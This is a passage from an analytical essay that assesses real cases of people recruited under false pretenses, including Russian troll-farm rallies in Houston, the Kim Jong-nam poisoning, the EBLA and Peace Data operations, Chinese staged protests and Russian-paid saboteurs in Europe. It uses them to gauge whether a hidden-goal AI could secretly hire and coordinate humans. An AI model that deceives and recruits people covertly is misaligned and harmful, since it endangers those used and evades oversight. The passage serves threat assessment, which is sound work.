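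Like the person who measured the bandstand's railings, the person outside the White House did not know who the sponsor was or what the task was for. The explanation was close to the truth, since Prigozhin really was the boss and the funder. But the job was over once somebody had photographed the sign, and the Agency did not have to combine it with anyone else's work. The episode is good evidence that a stranger will do a small, puzzling favor for a group that seems friendly, but not that many such favors can add up to a plan.

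The Agency may have hidden a more harmful purpose from an American it recruited to hold a poster at another rally. It promoted the rally, in Washington on July 9, 2016, under the title "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims", and the poster attributed praise of Sharia law to Clinton. At a rally with that title the poster might pass for support, but it could also have turned many voters against her. Within three weeks the Agency was using the same Facebook page to tell Muslims that Clinton was a bad choice. Prosecutors do not report what the person with the poster believed. If that person wanted Clinton to win, this would be a case of someone unknowingly working against their own goal, which none of the better-documented tasks can show.

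### Two crowds in Houston

The best-known case took place outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in downtown Houston, which had recently opened a library. An Agency page called Heart of Texas, which promoted Texan secession, announced a protest to "Stop Islamization of Texas" at noon on May 21, 2016. Another Agency page, United Muslims of America, announced a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. The Senate committee found that neither advertisement mentioned the other event.

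A few days before the protest, a supposed spokesman for Heart of Texas answered questions from the Houston Press by email, but nobody from the page attended. A lawyer for the Islamic center said no counterprotest was planned, but a large one appeared. Protesters carried American, Texan and Confederate flags, and at least one wore a "White Lives Matter" shirt. The two sides shouted at each other with police present, and the confrontation stayed verbal.

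Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the committee, disclosed the connection at a hearing in November 2017. The Texas Tribune quotes his complaint that operators in St. Petersburg could create events anywhere in the United States and had set Texans against each other at a cost of $200.

That figure covers only advertising and promotion for the two events. Employees had also spent many months attracting followers to the pages. By September 2016, the larger project that included the Agency's American work had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million, though this also paid for operations in Russia and other countries. An organizer that started with $200 and no audience could not expect the same result.

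Attendance estimates differ, but all of them show more counterprotesters than protesters. The Houston Press counted about 10 protesters and 60 counterprotesters. KHOU, a local television station, reported about a dozen protesters and quoted David Michael Smith of the Houston Socialist Movement, who estimated that there were about 135 counterprotesters, though organizers have a reason to overestimate their own turnout. In later interviews with researchers, participants estimated 80 to 100 counterprotesters and around a dozen protesters.

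Those interviews come from a study by Martin Riedl and five colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, described in *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021). The researchers spoke to 14 people, including counterprotesters, local organizers, journalists who covered the event and representatives of local organizations. They could not interview anyone who had come to protest against the center, because those protesters were few and belonged to no clear organization. What is known about their motives is therefore secondhand.

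Nobody on either side had been able to verify who ran the Facebook pages. People came partly because they recognized names or groups among those who said they would attend, including a member of the Aryan Renaissance Society, a neo-Nazi organization. Such a name made the threat credible. Interviewees also recalled that local journalists had cared much more about the conflict in the street than about who had organized the rallies.

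Heart of Texas eventually had some 250,000 followers. If a dozen people came to its Houston rally, that is about one for every 20,000. This ratio understates the response, since the page had fewer followers in May 2016 and many of them must have lived far from Houston, but the response was still tiny. The counterprotesters came largely through existing activist networks, whose members could call on people they already knew. Brad Limov, one of the researchers, concluded that getting people to act takes more than appeals on social media, even from a page of that size.

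The interviews also complicate Burr's account, in which each page produced its own crowd. Interviewees said that the counterprotest had formed in response to the Heart of Texas announcement. If they are right, United Muslims of America may have added little, because news of a white supremacist rally outside a mosque was enough to bring out opponents. Activists who have learned that a Russian company advertised their protest have a reason to stress their own networks. But their version fits the turnout better than the theory that the second Facebook page was several times as persuasive as the first while using the same methods.

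Provoking opponents in this way takes little effort, because the organizer doesn't have to persuade or instruct them, but it also gives the organizer little control. The Agency could predict that some people would object to a rally against Islam, but it couldn't control how many came or what they did there. Interviewees described the dozen protesters as frustrated, and nobody from Heart of Texas was there to tell them what to do next.

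### Washington, 2018

Two years later a similar dispute arose over a counterprotest in Washington, D.C. White nationalists were planning "Unite the Right 2" for August 2018, a year after the first Unite the Right rally turned deadly in Charlottesville, Virginia. A Facebook page called Resisters created an event to oppose it.

Facebook removed the event on July 31. On a press call that day, Facebook (2018) said that fake administrators of the Resisters page had brought in administrators of five legitimate pages as co-hosts. These pages helped build interest in the protest and posted information about transport, materials and locations. According to CBS News, about 2,600 users had expressed interest in the event and more than 600 had said they would attend.

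The evidence of a link to the Agency was weaker than in Houston. Facebook's statement *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018) reported that a known Agency account had shared a Resisters event, and that an Agency account had been an administrator of the Resisters page for seven minutes. Facebook had seen no Russian internet addresses. Hendrix writes that the activists were working with an Agency operative, but these facts don't establish that. *#TrollTracker*, by disinformation researchers at DFRLab, pointed to the page's unidiomatic English and its resemblance to earlier Russian accounts, and called Resisters the primary organizer of the counterprotest.

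The activists in Washington disagreed. "We are local organizers," Andrew Batcher of the Shut It Down DC coalition told Gizmodo. In a statement quoted by Bustle, the coalition said it had been meeting for weeks and had taken over an event created by outside groups so that it would stay accountable to local people. It said on Twitter that local organizers had supplied the messages, graphics and videos (DCist, 2018). One of the page's administrators was a real person, whom Vice identified as Brendan Orsinger, a 36-year-old Washington activist.

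Facebook's removal of the false page 12 days before the protest was a rough test of how much the event depended on it. Organizers set up a replacement, and HuffPost reported that more than 1,500 users soon marked themselves as attending or interested. On the day, thousands of counterprotesters faced about two dozen white supremacists, according to WGBH (2018). The protest no longer needed Resisters, whatever the page had contributed earlier. The test was imperfect because news about the removal may have drawn attention to the protest, and Facebook had offered to help promote a new page.

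The removal also did damage. News stories presented the activists as pawns of a Russian operation, and some organizers and would-be protesters were confused about whether the event was still on. WGBH suggests the creators of the false pages may have wanted that confusion. If so, exposing the operation gave them part of what they wanted. An organizer with a specific goal, such as an orange bandstand, would gain nothing from such publicity.

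### The argument about sincere participants

One person whom Riedl and colleagues interviewed learned of the Agency's role when they recognized themselves in a photograph on the front page of *The New York Times*. They laughed and told their wife, "Hey, they got me." But they said the event's origin "seemed immaterial", because going there to oppose hateful people was valid regardless.

This is a convincing defense of the decision to attend. The interviewee correctly expected hostile people outside the Islamic center. That was the belief that mattered most, and the Agency had not implanted the conviction behind it. Most of the coalition in Washington could make the same defense with even more confidence, since Resisters had not created the white nationalist rally they opposed.

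In Houston, however, the Agency had arranged the rally that the counterprotesters came to oppose. They chose to stand up to a dozen people with Confederate flags, but the Agency had chosen the place and time, and without its announcement there might have been nobody to oppose. The Agency wanted discord among Americans, which required people on both sides, so the counterprotesters could have good reasons for coming and still serve an aim they would reject.

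The political scientist Mark Jones told KUT that the Houston operation stoked ideologies that people already held. Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, found a similar method online. In 2016 tweets about Black Lives Matter and police shootings, they identified 29 Agency accounts that had a meaningful place in the discussion, with different accounts on opposite sides. The researchers note that sincere activists may not have recognized whom they were dealing with. An operation of this kind depends on sincere participants, so their sincerity does not prove that it has failed.

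After the Washington removal, EFF, a digital rights group, asked whether what makes a protest real is who organizes it or who attends. Who attends and why probably matter more to participants. Investigators want to know who organized it because the same organizer may also be organizing the opposing protest or planning the next event.

It may be more useful to ask whether participants would have acted differently had they known the truth. Riedl and colleagues write that they cannot settle whether being duped matters for someone whose motives are real. Some counterprotesters might have gone anyway, to keep neo-Nazis from having the street to themselves, while others might have stayed home and ignored the dozen protesters. The protesters had more reason to feel deceived, because Heart of Texas had presented itself as a group of proud Texans. The researchers could not find them to interview,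 so it is not known whether they would have cared.

The participants' reply is fairly reassuring about the AI scenario, because there is no good evidence that the Agency got a crowd to do something the crowd opposed. An AI whose goal has no sincere supporters could not copy the method directly. It would have to find causes that give people their own reasons to go to the right place, which is possible if that place is a street corner but much harder if it is a laboratory or a power station.

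### Did the Agency cause the events?

The Agency's role varied between events. It probably did cause the anti-Islam protest in Houston, since no local organization seems to have planned one. For the Florida rallies, the Agency supplied the date, the advertising and some money, while existing groups supplied people and local knowledge. A later rally in Miami, on September 11, 2016, may not have been a Russian idea. Prosecutors describe a telephone call in which a member of a Florida grassroots group asked one of the personas for help organizing it, and the Agency sent money for materials. In Washington two years later, whoever ran Resisters created a Facebook event for a protest that local activists were already organizing themselves.

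In these few cases, false pages drew only a handful of people when they relied on their own appeal. Crowds were larger when established groups brought people out, but those groups also decided what the event would be. This suggests that an organizer working through a false page has to choose between a small crowd it controls and a larger one that it controls only in part. It is similarly hard to tell how much credit foreign organizers deserve for later protests they tried to call.

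The Agency's records are not enough to determine how much it achieved. Employees reported the reach of their posts to managers every week, and managers presented the figures at meetings with Prigozhin. Because he paid them, they had good reason to claim credit for crowds that would have gathered without them. Shapiro's principal-agent problem can therefore mislead those at the center about their success. To measure the effect of the Agency's announcements, a researcher would need to compare towns where it announced rallies with similar towns where it announced nothing. Nobody has published such a comparison.

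Timing also makes it harder to tell how much the Agency contributed to turnout. On November 12, 2016, four days after the presidential election, it promoted one rally in New York supporting Trump and another opposing him. Many New Yorkers had strong feelings that week, and a protest announced when people are already angry will often draw a crowd, even though the organizer may have done little to bring it about.

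### The rallies and the five requirements

The rallies are strong evidence that an organizer can reach people and hide the sponsor. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen the Agency's posts, and its personas corresponded with local activists and campaign staff without arousing enough suspicion to stop the work. Heart of Texas called its Houston protest in May 2016, and Facebook did not disclose the Russian advertising until sixteen months later, in September 2017.

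The press began reporting on the Agency's American operations in June 2014. Employees responded by deleting email accounts, and the work continued because the public could not connect the company with particular personas. Facebook and federal investigators later made that connection by tracing accounts and payments. On September 13, 2017, employee Irina Kaverzina wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues had been covering their tracks.

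The evidence about getting people to act is more limited. The Agency could bring some people to events that matched their convictions, and it could get a costume, a cage or a course of classes for a few hundred or a thousand dollars. Its large audience made it easier to find those people, but hardly any of its followers did anything beyond clicking. In Houston, a page with hundreds of thousands of followers drew fewer than twenty people, a discouraging result for an operation that needs twenty people at one address.

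We learn least from this case about how to divide a hidden goal into tasks. The Agency wanted to sow discord, and each rally could do that on its own. If nobody came to a rally in one city, a rally in another could still succeed, and the Agency could call a third the next month. It never had to make a hundred recruits' work fit together in the right order. Most participants didn't know about the sponsor but understood what they were doing. The main exception was the birthday sign, a task that didn't have to be combined with any other.

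The Agency used a large staff to monitor results and make corrections. By July 2016 more than 80 employees worked on the American project, almost as many as the 100 activists in RBC's estimate. They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and managers reviewed their posts and criticized those that missed the point. Many of the employees who ran the accounts also recruited people for rallies. Once a rally began, local coordinators, who knew its aim, had to deal with whatever happened.

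Current AI systems could do much of this office work, such as keeping a persona consistent, answering messages at night and recording who had agreed to what. That would make an operation like the Agency's cheaper, but it would not necessarily bring more people to its rallies. In Houston, the Agency sent its invitation to far more people than it needed, but too few were willing to attend.

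## Other recorded cases of people hired under false pretenses

People at the Agency's rallies were often wrong about who had organized them, but they knew they were attending a rally. Other organizers have also hidden what the participants were really doing. In 2017 two women took part in a killing at an airport, and both said afterwards that they had thought it was a prank for a television show.

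### A killing rehearsed as a prank

Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, died on February 13, 2017, after Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, wiped poison on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Most of the detail about the women's recruitment comes from their lawyers, who had strong reason to make it sound innocent.

On their account, different men recruited them. Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam murder* (2018) reports that a taxi driver approached Siti Aisyah at a nightclub in early January and asked if she would take part in a Japanese prank show. He then took her to a shopping mall to meet "James", a North Korean named Ri Ji U who posed as Japanese. She played her first pranks that day for 400 ringgit, or $102. The Associated Press's *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks* lists five more days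 of pranks by January 15, at the airport and at hotels and malls, for 650 ringgit a day including taxi fare. Her pay for the six days came to about $930. James also gave her money for a flight to Cambodia, where she expected to play more pranks.

According to the South China Morning Post, a friend of Huong's told Vietnamese police that another North Korean suspect, Ri Ji-hyon, had recruited Huong. Her lawyer said she practiced at an airport in Vietnam two weeks before the killing, according to Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*. A camera filmed her practicing at Kuala Lumpur's airport two days before the killing.

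If the women's story is true, they were deceived mainly through the rehearsals. Most people would be suspicious of a stranger who offered them money to wipe something on a traveler's face. Someone who had already played pranks for several days and seen nobody get hurt would be much less suspicious. These women could rely on their own experience, while the bandstand painters had only the organizer's word that the council had hired them.

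But the rehearsals took a lot of in-person work. Prosecutors charged four North Koreans along with the women, so there were two suspected organizers for each recruit, not counting the taxi driver. Someone had to pose as a television producer in a shopping mall. An AI would have to hire people to do that, and they would need their own cover story.

The courts never settled what the women knew. Prosecutors said the women knew they were handling poison. The defense said Siti Aisyah's messages and calls to James fitted the prank story. The judge, Azmi Ariffin, was not persuaded. In August 2018 he inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four North Koreans and ordered the women to present their defense, as Euronews reported in *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018). He ruled only that they had a case to answer, and neither woman's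 murder charge reached a verdict.

Siti Aisyah went free in March 2019. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* describes the evidence against her as weaker than the airport footage of Huong, who washed her hands after the attack. A prankster with dirty hands would also wash them, so this doesn't show that Huong knew she was taking part in a murder. On April 1, Huong pleaded guilty to "causing hurt by dangerous weapons" and was sentenced to three years and four months, with release due in May, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019). A murder conviction would have meant a mandatory death sentence. The Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributes the dropped murder charges to behind-the-scenes negotiations that put diplomacy first. The outcome is therefore poor evidence of whether the women were innocent agents, meaning people used to commit a crime without knowing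 it.

The four North Koreans left Malaysia on the morning of the killing. Airport cameras had recorded the women, and police arrested Huong two days later, but by then secrecy no longer mattered to the plan. Although the plot was exposed almost immediately, Malaysia never officially accused North Korea, and the judge found too little proof that the killing was political. The two women spent about two years in custody and faced execution for most of that time.

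### Jobs at a charity and a news site

In most deceptions, the work looks like an ordinary job, so it needs no rehearsal. People linked to the Agency hired workers this way twice after its American rallies, first for an office in Ghana and then for a news site.

Eliminating Barriers for the Liberation of Africa (EBLA) presented itself as a human rights charity. According to CNN's March 2020 investigation *Russian election meddling is back*, sixteen Ghanaians, mostly in their twenties, worked for it near Accra, Ghana, using mobile phones to post about racism and police violence in the United States. Managers assigned topics and recommended posting in the late afternoon and at night, when Americans were awake. One employee told CNN that she had no idea she would be working as a Russian troll.

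The man in charge called himself Mr. Amara and claimed to be South African, but he was Seth Wiredu, a Ghanaian who lived in Russia. Wiredu told CNN he paid for EBLA out of his own income, but Ghanaian security sources said all its money came from Russia. He collected the employees' passwords and had them report every week on how many people their accounts reached. EBLA also filled at least eight positions in Nigeria and advertised one in Charleston, South Carolina.

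Some employees were more deceived than others. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, Facebook's announcement of the case, Gleicher (2020) writes that some people ran the network wittingly and others unwittingly. Several employees had heard Wiredu speak Russian. Some account profiles gave false locations in Florida or Brooklyn, and whoever wrote them knew the locations were false. An employee could perhaps accept these as a charity's way of getting attention without suspecting that the charity itself was a front.

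Facebook removed 49 Facebook accounts, 69 pages and 85 Instagram accounts, and Twitter removed 71 accounts. The Instagram accounts had about 265,000 followers, roughly two-thirds of them in the United States, while the Facebook pages had only 13,500. The network was about nine months old and still building its audience.

Unwitting recruits have no reason to be discreet, which made the EBLA office easy to find. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020), in *IRA in Ghana*, an analysis by the research company Graphika, found posts about American news with location tags from the suburbs of Accra. Some accounts displayed Ghanaian phone numbers. The sponsor was harder to identify. Many accounts belonged to real people and lacked the stolen photographs and invented names that investigators usually look for. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who helped discover the network, called this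 the best way to hide disinformation. He said in The Nation Thailand's *Facebook, Twitter suspend Russia-linked operation targeting African Americans on social media* that it took three steps to get from the accounts to Russian money.

Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren tipped off CNN about EBLA, and CNN reporters went to Ghana. Facebook found EBLA through its own search for foreign interference. Ghana's security services suspected "organized radicalism" and raided the compound on February 6, 2020, five weeks before the public learned of the Russian connection. One employee described lying on the ground at gunpoint. In early March, Wiredu gathered his workers and told them to open new accounts.

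Peace Data was a news site that had no office and claimed to be independent. Its editors were personas with AI-generated portraits, used to recruit writers through social media and freelance job sites. Wanless and Walters (2020), in *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine*, count more than twenty journalists who unwittingly worked for the operation for up to $250 an article. Laura Walters was one of them. Another had just lost a hospitality job in the pandemic, and a third hoped that a published article would help her get a full-time position.

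The organizers used just 13 Facebook accounts and two pages, plus a similar number of accounts on Twitter and LinkedIn. Between February and August 2020 the site published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic, though many were copied from elsewhere. In *IRA Again* (2020), Nimmo, François and colleagues found no sign that the freelancers were insincere. The site's themes and the groups where its personas posted suggested that the organizers were trying to attract left-wing readers and turn them against Joe Biden's presidential campaign. Only about 5 percent of the English articles dealt mainly with the American election or its candidates.

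This case comes closer than the rallies to hiding a purpose, because a writer could dislike Biden and still refuse to help a foreign company defeat him. Each writer saw one commission while the editors chose the overall mix, but anyone could read the whole site, so the compartmentalization was weak. The tasks also barely depended on one another, so if a writer missed a deadline, Peace Data lost only one article.

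The campaign recruited writers more easily than it attracted readers. Wanless and Walters report that 96 percent of 323 articles received fewer than a hundred shares on social media. The English Facebook page had 198 likes. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) called the campaign largely unsuccessful.

The investigation began with an FBI tip about activity outside Facebook. Graphika's analysts point out that hiring real writers helps an operation avoid the language mistakes foreign employees make, but also creates "a pool of witnesses". Walters later co-wrote an analysis of the operation that had hired her. The analysis quotes an email from the site's invented communications manager.

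Of these cases, Peace Data is the closest to what an AI could do alone, because the recruits worked online for ordinary pay and dealt only with false identities. One persona tweeted only on weekdays, within a period of about eight hours, which suggests that an employee ran it during office hours. Software could have done that person's job at any hour, but it would still have had to attract readers.

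### Protests made for the camera

Chinese-linked campaigns have tried both to hire protesters and to summon them for free. The cybersecurity company Mandiant reported on both attempts.

In April 2021 a network of false accounts posted thousands of messages calling on Asian Americans to protest in New York City on April 24 against the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, the virologist Li-Meng Yan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Serabian and Foster (2021), in *Pro-PRC Influence Campaign Expands to Dozens of Social Media Platforms*, found no evidence that anybody came. The accounts still declared the protest a success and circulated a photograph of a demonstrator with Yan's face on a sign. The photograph was an altered picture from a rally against racial discrimination in Jamestown, New York.

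That rally suggests that people were willing to protest against racism that week, but the network seems to have lacked a way of reaching them that they would trust. The Agency had built an audience before it called its rallies, whereas the 2021 network posted on some 30 social media platforms and 40 other sites, often with identical text. Software can easily post in large volumes, but this failure is a reason not to assume that an AI could draw a crowd by posting more.

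The following year, someone seems to have paid protesters instead. *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services* (Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues, 2023) describes two small demonstrations in Washington around June and September 2022. The first was supposedly a response to a summit on religious freedom, and the second to an American ban on goods from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government is accused of abusing the Uyghur minority. Participants held placards and chanted about racial discrimination, abortion and solar panel parts. A campaign linked to Haixun, a public relations company in Shanghai, then circulated videos of both events through fake news sites and paid promoters.

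Mandiant's case is circumstantial, with no direct evidence that Haixun paid the people in the videos. Its researchers traced the videos to their source and obtained information that an unnamed client had allegedly commissioned the protests through that source. Haixun's clients include Chinese police and government agencies, but it is unclear whether the state paid for the campaign, according to The Record's *Pro-China influence campaign allegedly financed staged protests in Washington*.

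It is even less certain what the protesters knew. Atlas News' *Chinese Marketing Firm Orchestrates Pro-Beijing Influence Campaign in the US* (2023) describes some as musicians and actors from the Washington area who appeared not to know about the influence operation. Mandiant's report contains no such finding. If this description is right, these people differed from the Agency's crowds, because an actor can hold a placard for a fee without believing what it says. An organizer who pays performers doesn't need a cause they believe in, but the performers know that somebody is paying for a performance and can ask who.

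Both campaigns mainly needed pictures. The 2021 campaign used a doctored photograph when no crowd came, and the 2022 campaign needed only a handful of people on camera. The bandstand organizer can't rely on pictures, because the real bandstand has to be painted from white to orange.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Recruits | Length of the deception | Human intermediaries | How it came to light |
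|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, 2017 | 2 women | Under six weeks for Siti Aisyah | A taxi driver, and handlers who met the women in person | A fatal attack in public, on camera |
| EBLA, 2019–2020 | 16 staff in Ghana, some of them witting, and at least 8 positions in Nigeria | About eight months until the raid | A manager on site | Academic researchers, Facebook and Ghanaian security services |
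| Peace Data, 2020 | More than 20 writers | Under six months from the first original articles | None known | A tip from the FBI |
| New York, 2021 | None known | None | None known | The network's own public posts |
| Washington, 2022 | Two small groups | Unknown | Whoever staged and filmed the protests | The campaign's promotion of the videos |

Whether a scheme needs people on the spot seems to depend more on how strange the task is than on how many people are recruited. The two women needed handlers who met them, paid them and watched them practice, while more than twenty writers needed only emails and a payment account, because freelancers often write for editors they have never met. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because recruits don't need anyone to explain a familiar kind of job.

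These cases also leave a gap in the evidence, because none of the organizers got twenty strangers to perform different tasks that combined into something all of them would have refused to do. The women in Kuala Lumpur, if they told the truth, did not know what they were really doing, but there were only two of them and they had much the same task. EBLA and Peace Data had more people, but those people understood the work they did.

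No recruit is known to have exposed any of these operations, although the FBI's tip about Peace Data may have started with a suspicious writer. Recruits helped investigators afterwards by describing their managers and handing over messages. This later evidence is less of a risk to an organizer whose plan ends on a fixed date than to one who wants to use the same method again.

### Operations missing from the record

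These cases became public for different reasons. Security cameras filmed the attack on Kim Jong-nam, investigators were already watching for the Agency's old associates, and the campaign behind the Washington protests advertised them itself. If videos of those protests had not appeared on websites that Mandiant was already studying, the two groups with placards would have looked like any other small protest in the capital. Mandiant found no independent account of either event.

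The same problem affects the totals that companies publish. Facebook (2020) reported removing over 100 networks since 2017 for coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for groups of accounts that work together to mislead people. The *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) from Meta, Facebook's parent company, adds networks based in Benin, Ghana and China. These totals include only what investigators caught, so a rise could mean more operations, better detection or both. Police and court records of paid sabotage in Europe have the same limitation.

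Quiet failures are missing from the record, as well as undetected operations. Researchers could write about the New York call because it failed in public. An organizer who sends fifty private offers and gets no reply leaves almost nothing to report, and neither the organizer nor the recipients have much reason to mention it. Such failures may be very common.

The two gaps distort the record in different ways. In an invented example, organizers make 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed and 70 fail. Investigators discover 10 of the successes but only 2 of the failures, since most failures never produce anything to discover. The record then contains 12 cases, 83 percent of them successes, although the true success rate is 30 percent. It also omits 20 successes. Anyone who relied on it would greatly overestimate how often such attempts work and underestimate how many have worked. With other detection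 rates, the success rate in the record could be too low instead.

Selection also affects how these operations appear to get caught. Facebook connected both EBLA and Peace Data to people from the Agency, and Mandiant connected the Washington videos to a network it had exposed before. Connections to known groups may seem to be the usual cause of discovery only because investigators search where they have already found something. A new organizer, human or AI, would have no such history to trace, although it would also lack the Agency's experience and audience.

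Investigators who discover an operation may catch only part of it. Linvill told CNN that he once gave Twitter a set of false Ghanaian accounts, which the company suspended, and that another set had replaced them a week later.

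## Data on covert recruits in Europe, 2022 to 2026

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, people with no intelligence training have set fires, photographed infrastructure and painted graffiti across Europe for Russian paymasters. Researchers call them low-level agents. Police have identified enough of them for researchers to build datasets and look for patterns that a few cases would not show.

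### Why Russia began hiring strangers

Many Russian spies in Europe used to work from embassies under cover as diplomats, but European governments expelled them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in 2024 that most of the more than 750 expelled diplomats had been spies, according to The New York Times' *The Ex-Taxi Driver at the Center of Russia’s Shadow War*.

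Western officials blame these expulsions for the rise in recruits found online, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. They say Russia has given some of the work to former recruiters for Wagner, the mercenary group of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also funded the Internet Research Agency. These recruiters once signed up soldiers in poor Russian regions and now look for Europeans who need money. The Kremlin denies involvement in sabotage.

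The expulsions may be only part of the explanation. Experts quoted in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an undercover investigation by a network of journalists, say the war also keeps Russia's better-trained people busy. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from an American research organization, compares the change to Russia's military approach of making up for shortages with numbers and accepting heavy losses. In both accounts, Russia hires amateurs because it lacks professionals. An AI with no loyal staff would have the same shortage from the start.

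### What the datasets count

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the Dutch think tank International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, counted by ICCT and its partner Globsec. They range from bomb plots to stickers and graffiti, with the most in Poland (31) and France (20).

According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026), the dataset includes an incident only if a completed investigation or other available evidence allows researchers to attribute it to Moscow with confidence. The first edition, which ran to July 2025, had 110 incidents, 89 that went ahead and 21 that authorities foiled, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*. The 2026 update added 41 incidents, but 29 were older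 cases that had only just come to light, so the total for recent months is probably too low.

The attribution rule excludes operations that hid their sponsor completely, and there may be many of them. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Some of the 320 surely had nothing to do with Russia, but police rarely identify the perpetrators, so the true number of Russian operations could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

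The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank, counted 61 incidents of Russian "hybrid activity" from September to December 2025, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). ICCT counted only 12 over a somewhat longer period. IISS also found that sabotage increased by 16 percent in the year to September 2026, while arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11.

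ICCT has identified 172 people behind the incidents it recorded, and about 95 percent of them had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. The figure covers only people investigators could identify, most of whom had to be in Europe to do the job. An officer who gives orders from Moscow is much less likely to be identified, so professionals probably make up more than 5 percent of the people involved in these operations.

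Almost all of the 172 recruits wanted money, including most of those who sympathized with the Kremlin. Forty-four had criminal records, and 25 were 21 or younger. About half had traveled to the target country for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros. Roughly 90 percent acted with at least one other person, so they could compare what they had been told. The bandstand example, with its twenty separate errands, is therefore not typical.

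Many of the younger recruits did not know who the real client was, but ICCT does not say how many of the 172 were unaware. Of the 26 it classes as believers in the Russian cause, all but one knew. Handlers sometimes lied about the purpose as well. After one arson attempt failed, they offered white supremacists a bounty to burn the same house, falsely claiming that its residents were people of color. Like the Agency's Houston rally, this offer relied on hostility that people already felt. Anyone who accepted would have known they were committing arson, but would have been wrong about the sponsor, the residents and the reason for the attack.

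### The structure of the networks

*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) uses a dataset of people instead of incidents, covering 145 low-level agents involved in sabotage, arson and other disruptive acts from 2022 to 2025. The full article, *Russia's low-level agents*, codes them by demographic characteristics, role, deployment and place in an organization. It uses descriptive statistics to summarize the group, inferential statistics to test for patterns, and social network analysis to study who was connected to whom.

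Most of the agents were men, typically in their mid-thirties. Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. ICCT likewise found that the largest group was people from former Soviet states who had settled elsewhere in Europe, often refugees without secure work. Teenagers looking for excitement were a minority.

Schuurman found both hierarchy, where a network's contacts lead up through a few people, and compartmentalization, where its groups have little contact except through those people. Intelligence officers appear to work through handlers and intermediaries, who deal with the agents below them.

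Lindelauf's model of covert networks scores layered cells lower than a star, in which one person deals with everybody. But the model counts each exposed member as an equal loss. A sponsor that cares far more about its officers than its recruits has good reason to accept slower communication for extra layers.

The data may overstate compartmentalization, because a contact that investigators missed looks the same as one that never existed. If one officer directed two groups and police connected him to neither, the groups would appear separate. Some of the connections that police did find embarrassed Russia, because careless security by its intelligence officers had exposed their direct contact with agents, which the intermediaries were supposed to prevent.

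More than a third of the agents took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries. Both shares may be misleading, since a person who does more jobs has more chances to be caught. If 100 people do one job each, 20 people do three each, and each job has a 10 percent chance of eventually leading police to the person who did it, police would identify about 10 of the first group and 5 of the second. A third of the identified agents would be repeat offenders, although the true share is a sixth. Investigators also miss some earlier jobs by the agents they catch, which would lower the measured share.

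Reusing recruits is risky for the sponsor. Someone who has worked in three countries can lead the police to connect three operations, even if the other recruits in each operation have never heard of those in the other two.

### A warehouse fire in London

On the night of March 20, 2024, a fire damaged two warehouse units in Leyton, east London. The businesses there shipped goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment. Nobody was hurt, but the fire cost about £1.3 million in total. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) explain who recruited whom and what each person knew.

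Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicester, joined a Wagner chat group in June 2023, and two anonymous accounts soon offered him paid "missions". He passed the warehouse job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London. Reeves recruited a friend, Nii Mensah, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother.

| Person | Brought in by | Knew the job was arson | Knew whom it served and why | Outcome |
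|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Wagner accounts | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No Russian caught |
| Earl | Made contact himself | Yes | Yes | 17 years in custody |
| Reeves | Earl | Yes | Only afterwards | 12 years |
| Mensah | Reeves | Yes | Only afterwards | 9 years |
| Rose | Mensah | Yes | Only afterwards | 8 years, 10 months |
| Asmena | Mensah | Yes | Only afterwards | 7 years |
| The driver | Asmena | Not proved | Not proved | Acquitted |

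The prison terms for Earl, Reeves and Rose also cover other offenses. Earl's includes a drug charge and a plot against a Russian dissident in Mayfair, central London.

The Crown Prosecution Service and the judge both accepted that the three men who carried out the attack did not know who the sponsor was. The men also did not know the purpose, because they were unaware that the warehouse had any connection with the war. Reeves told a probation officer that someone online had described the target as a "bad person". But they did understand the nature of the task, since anyone who agrees to burn down a stranger's warehouse for money knows that it is a serious crime.

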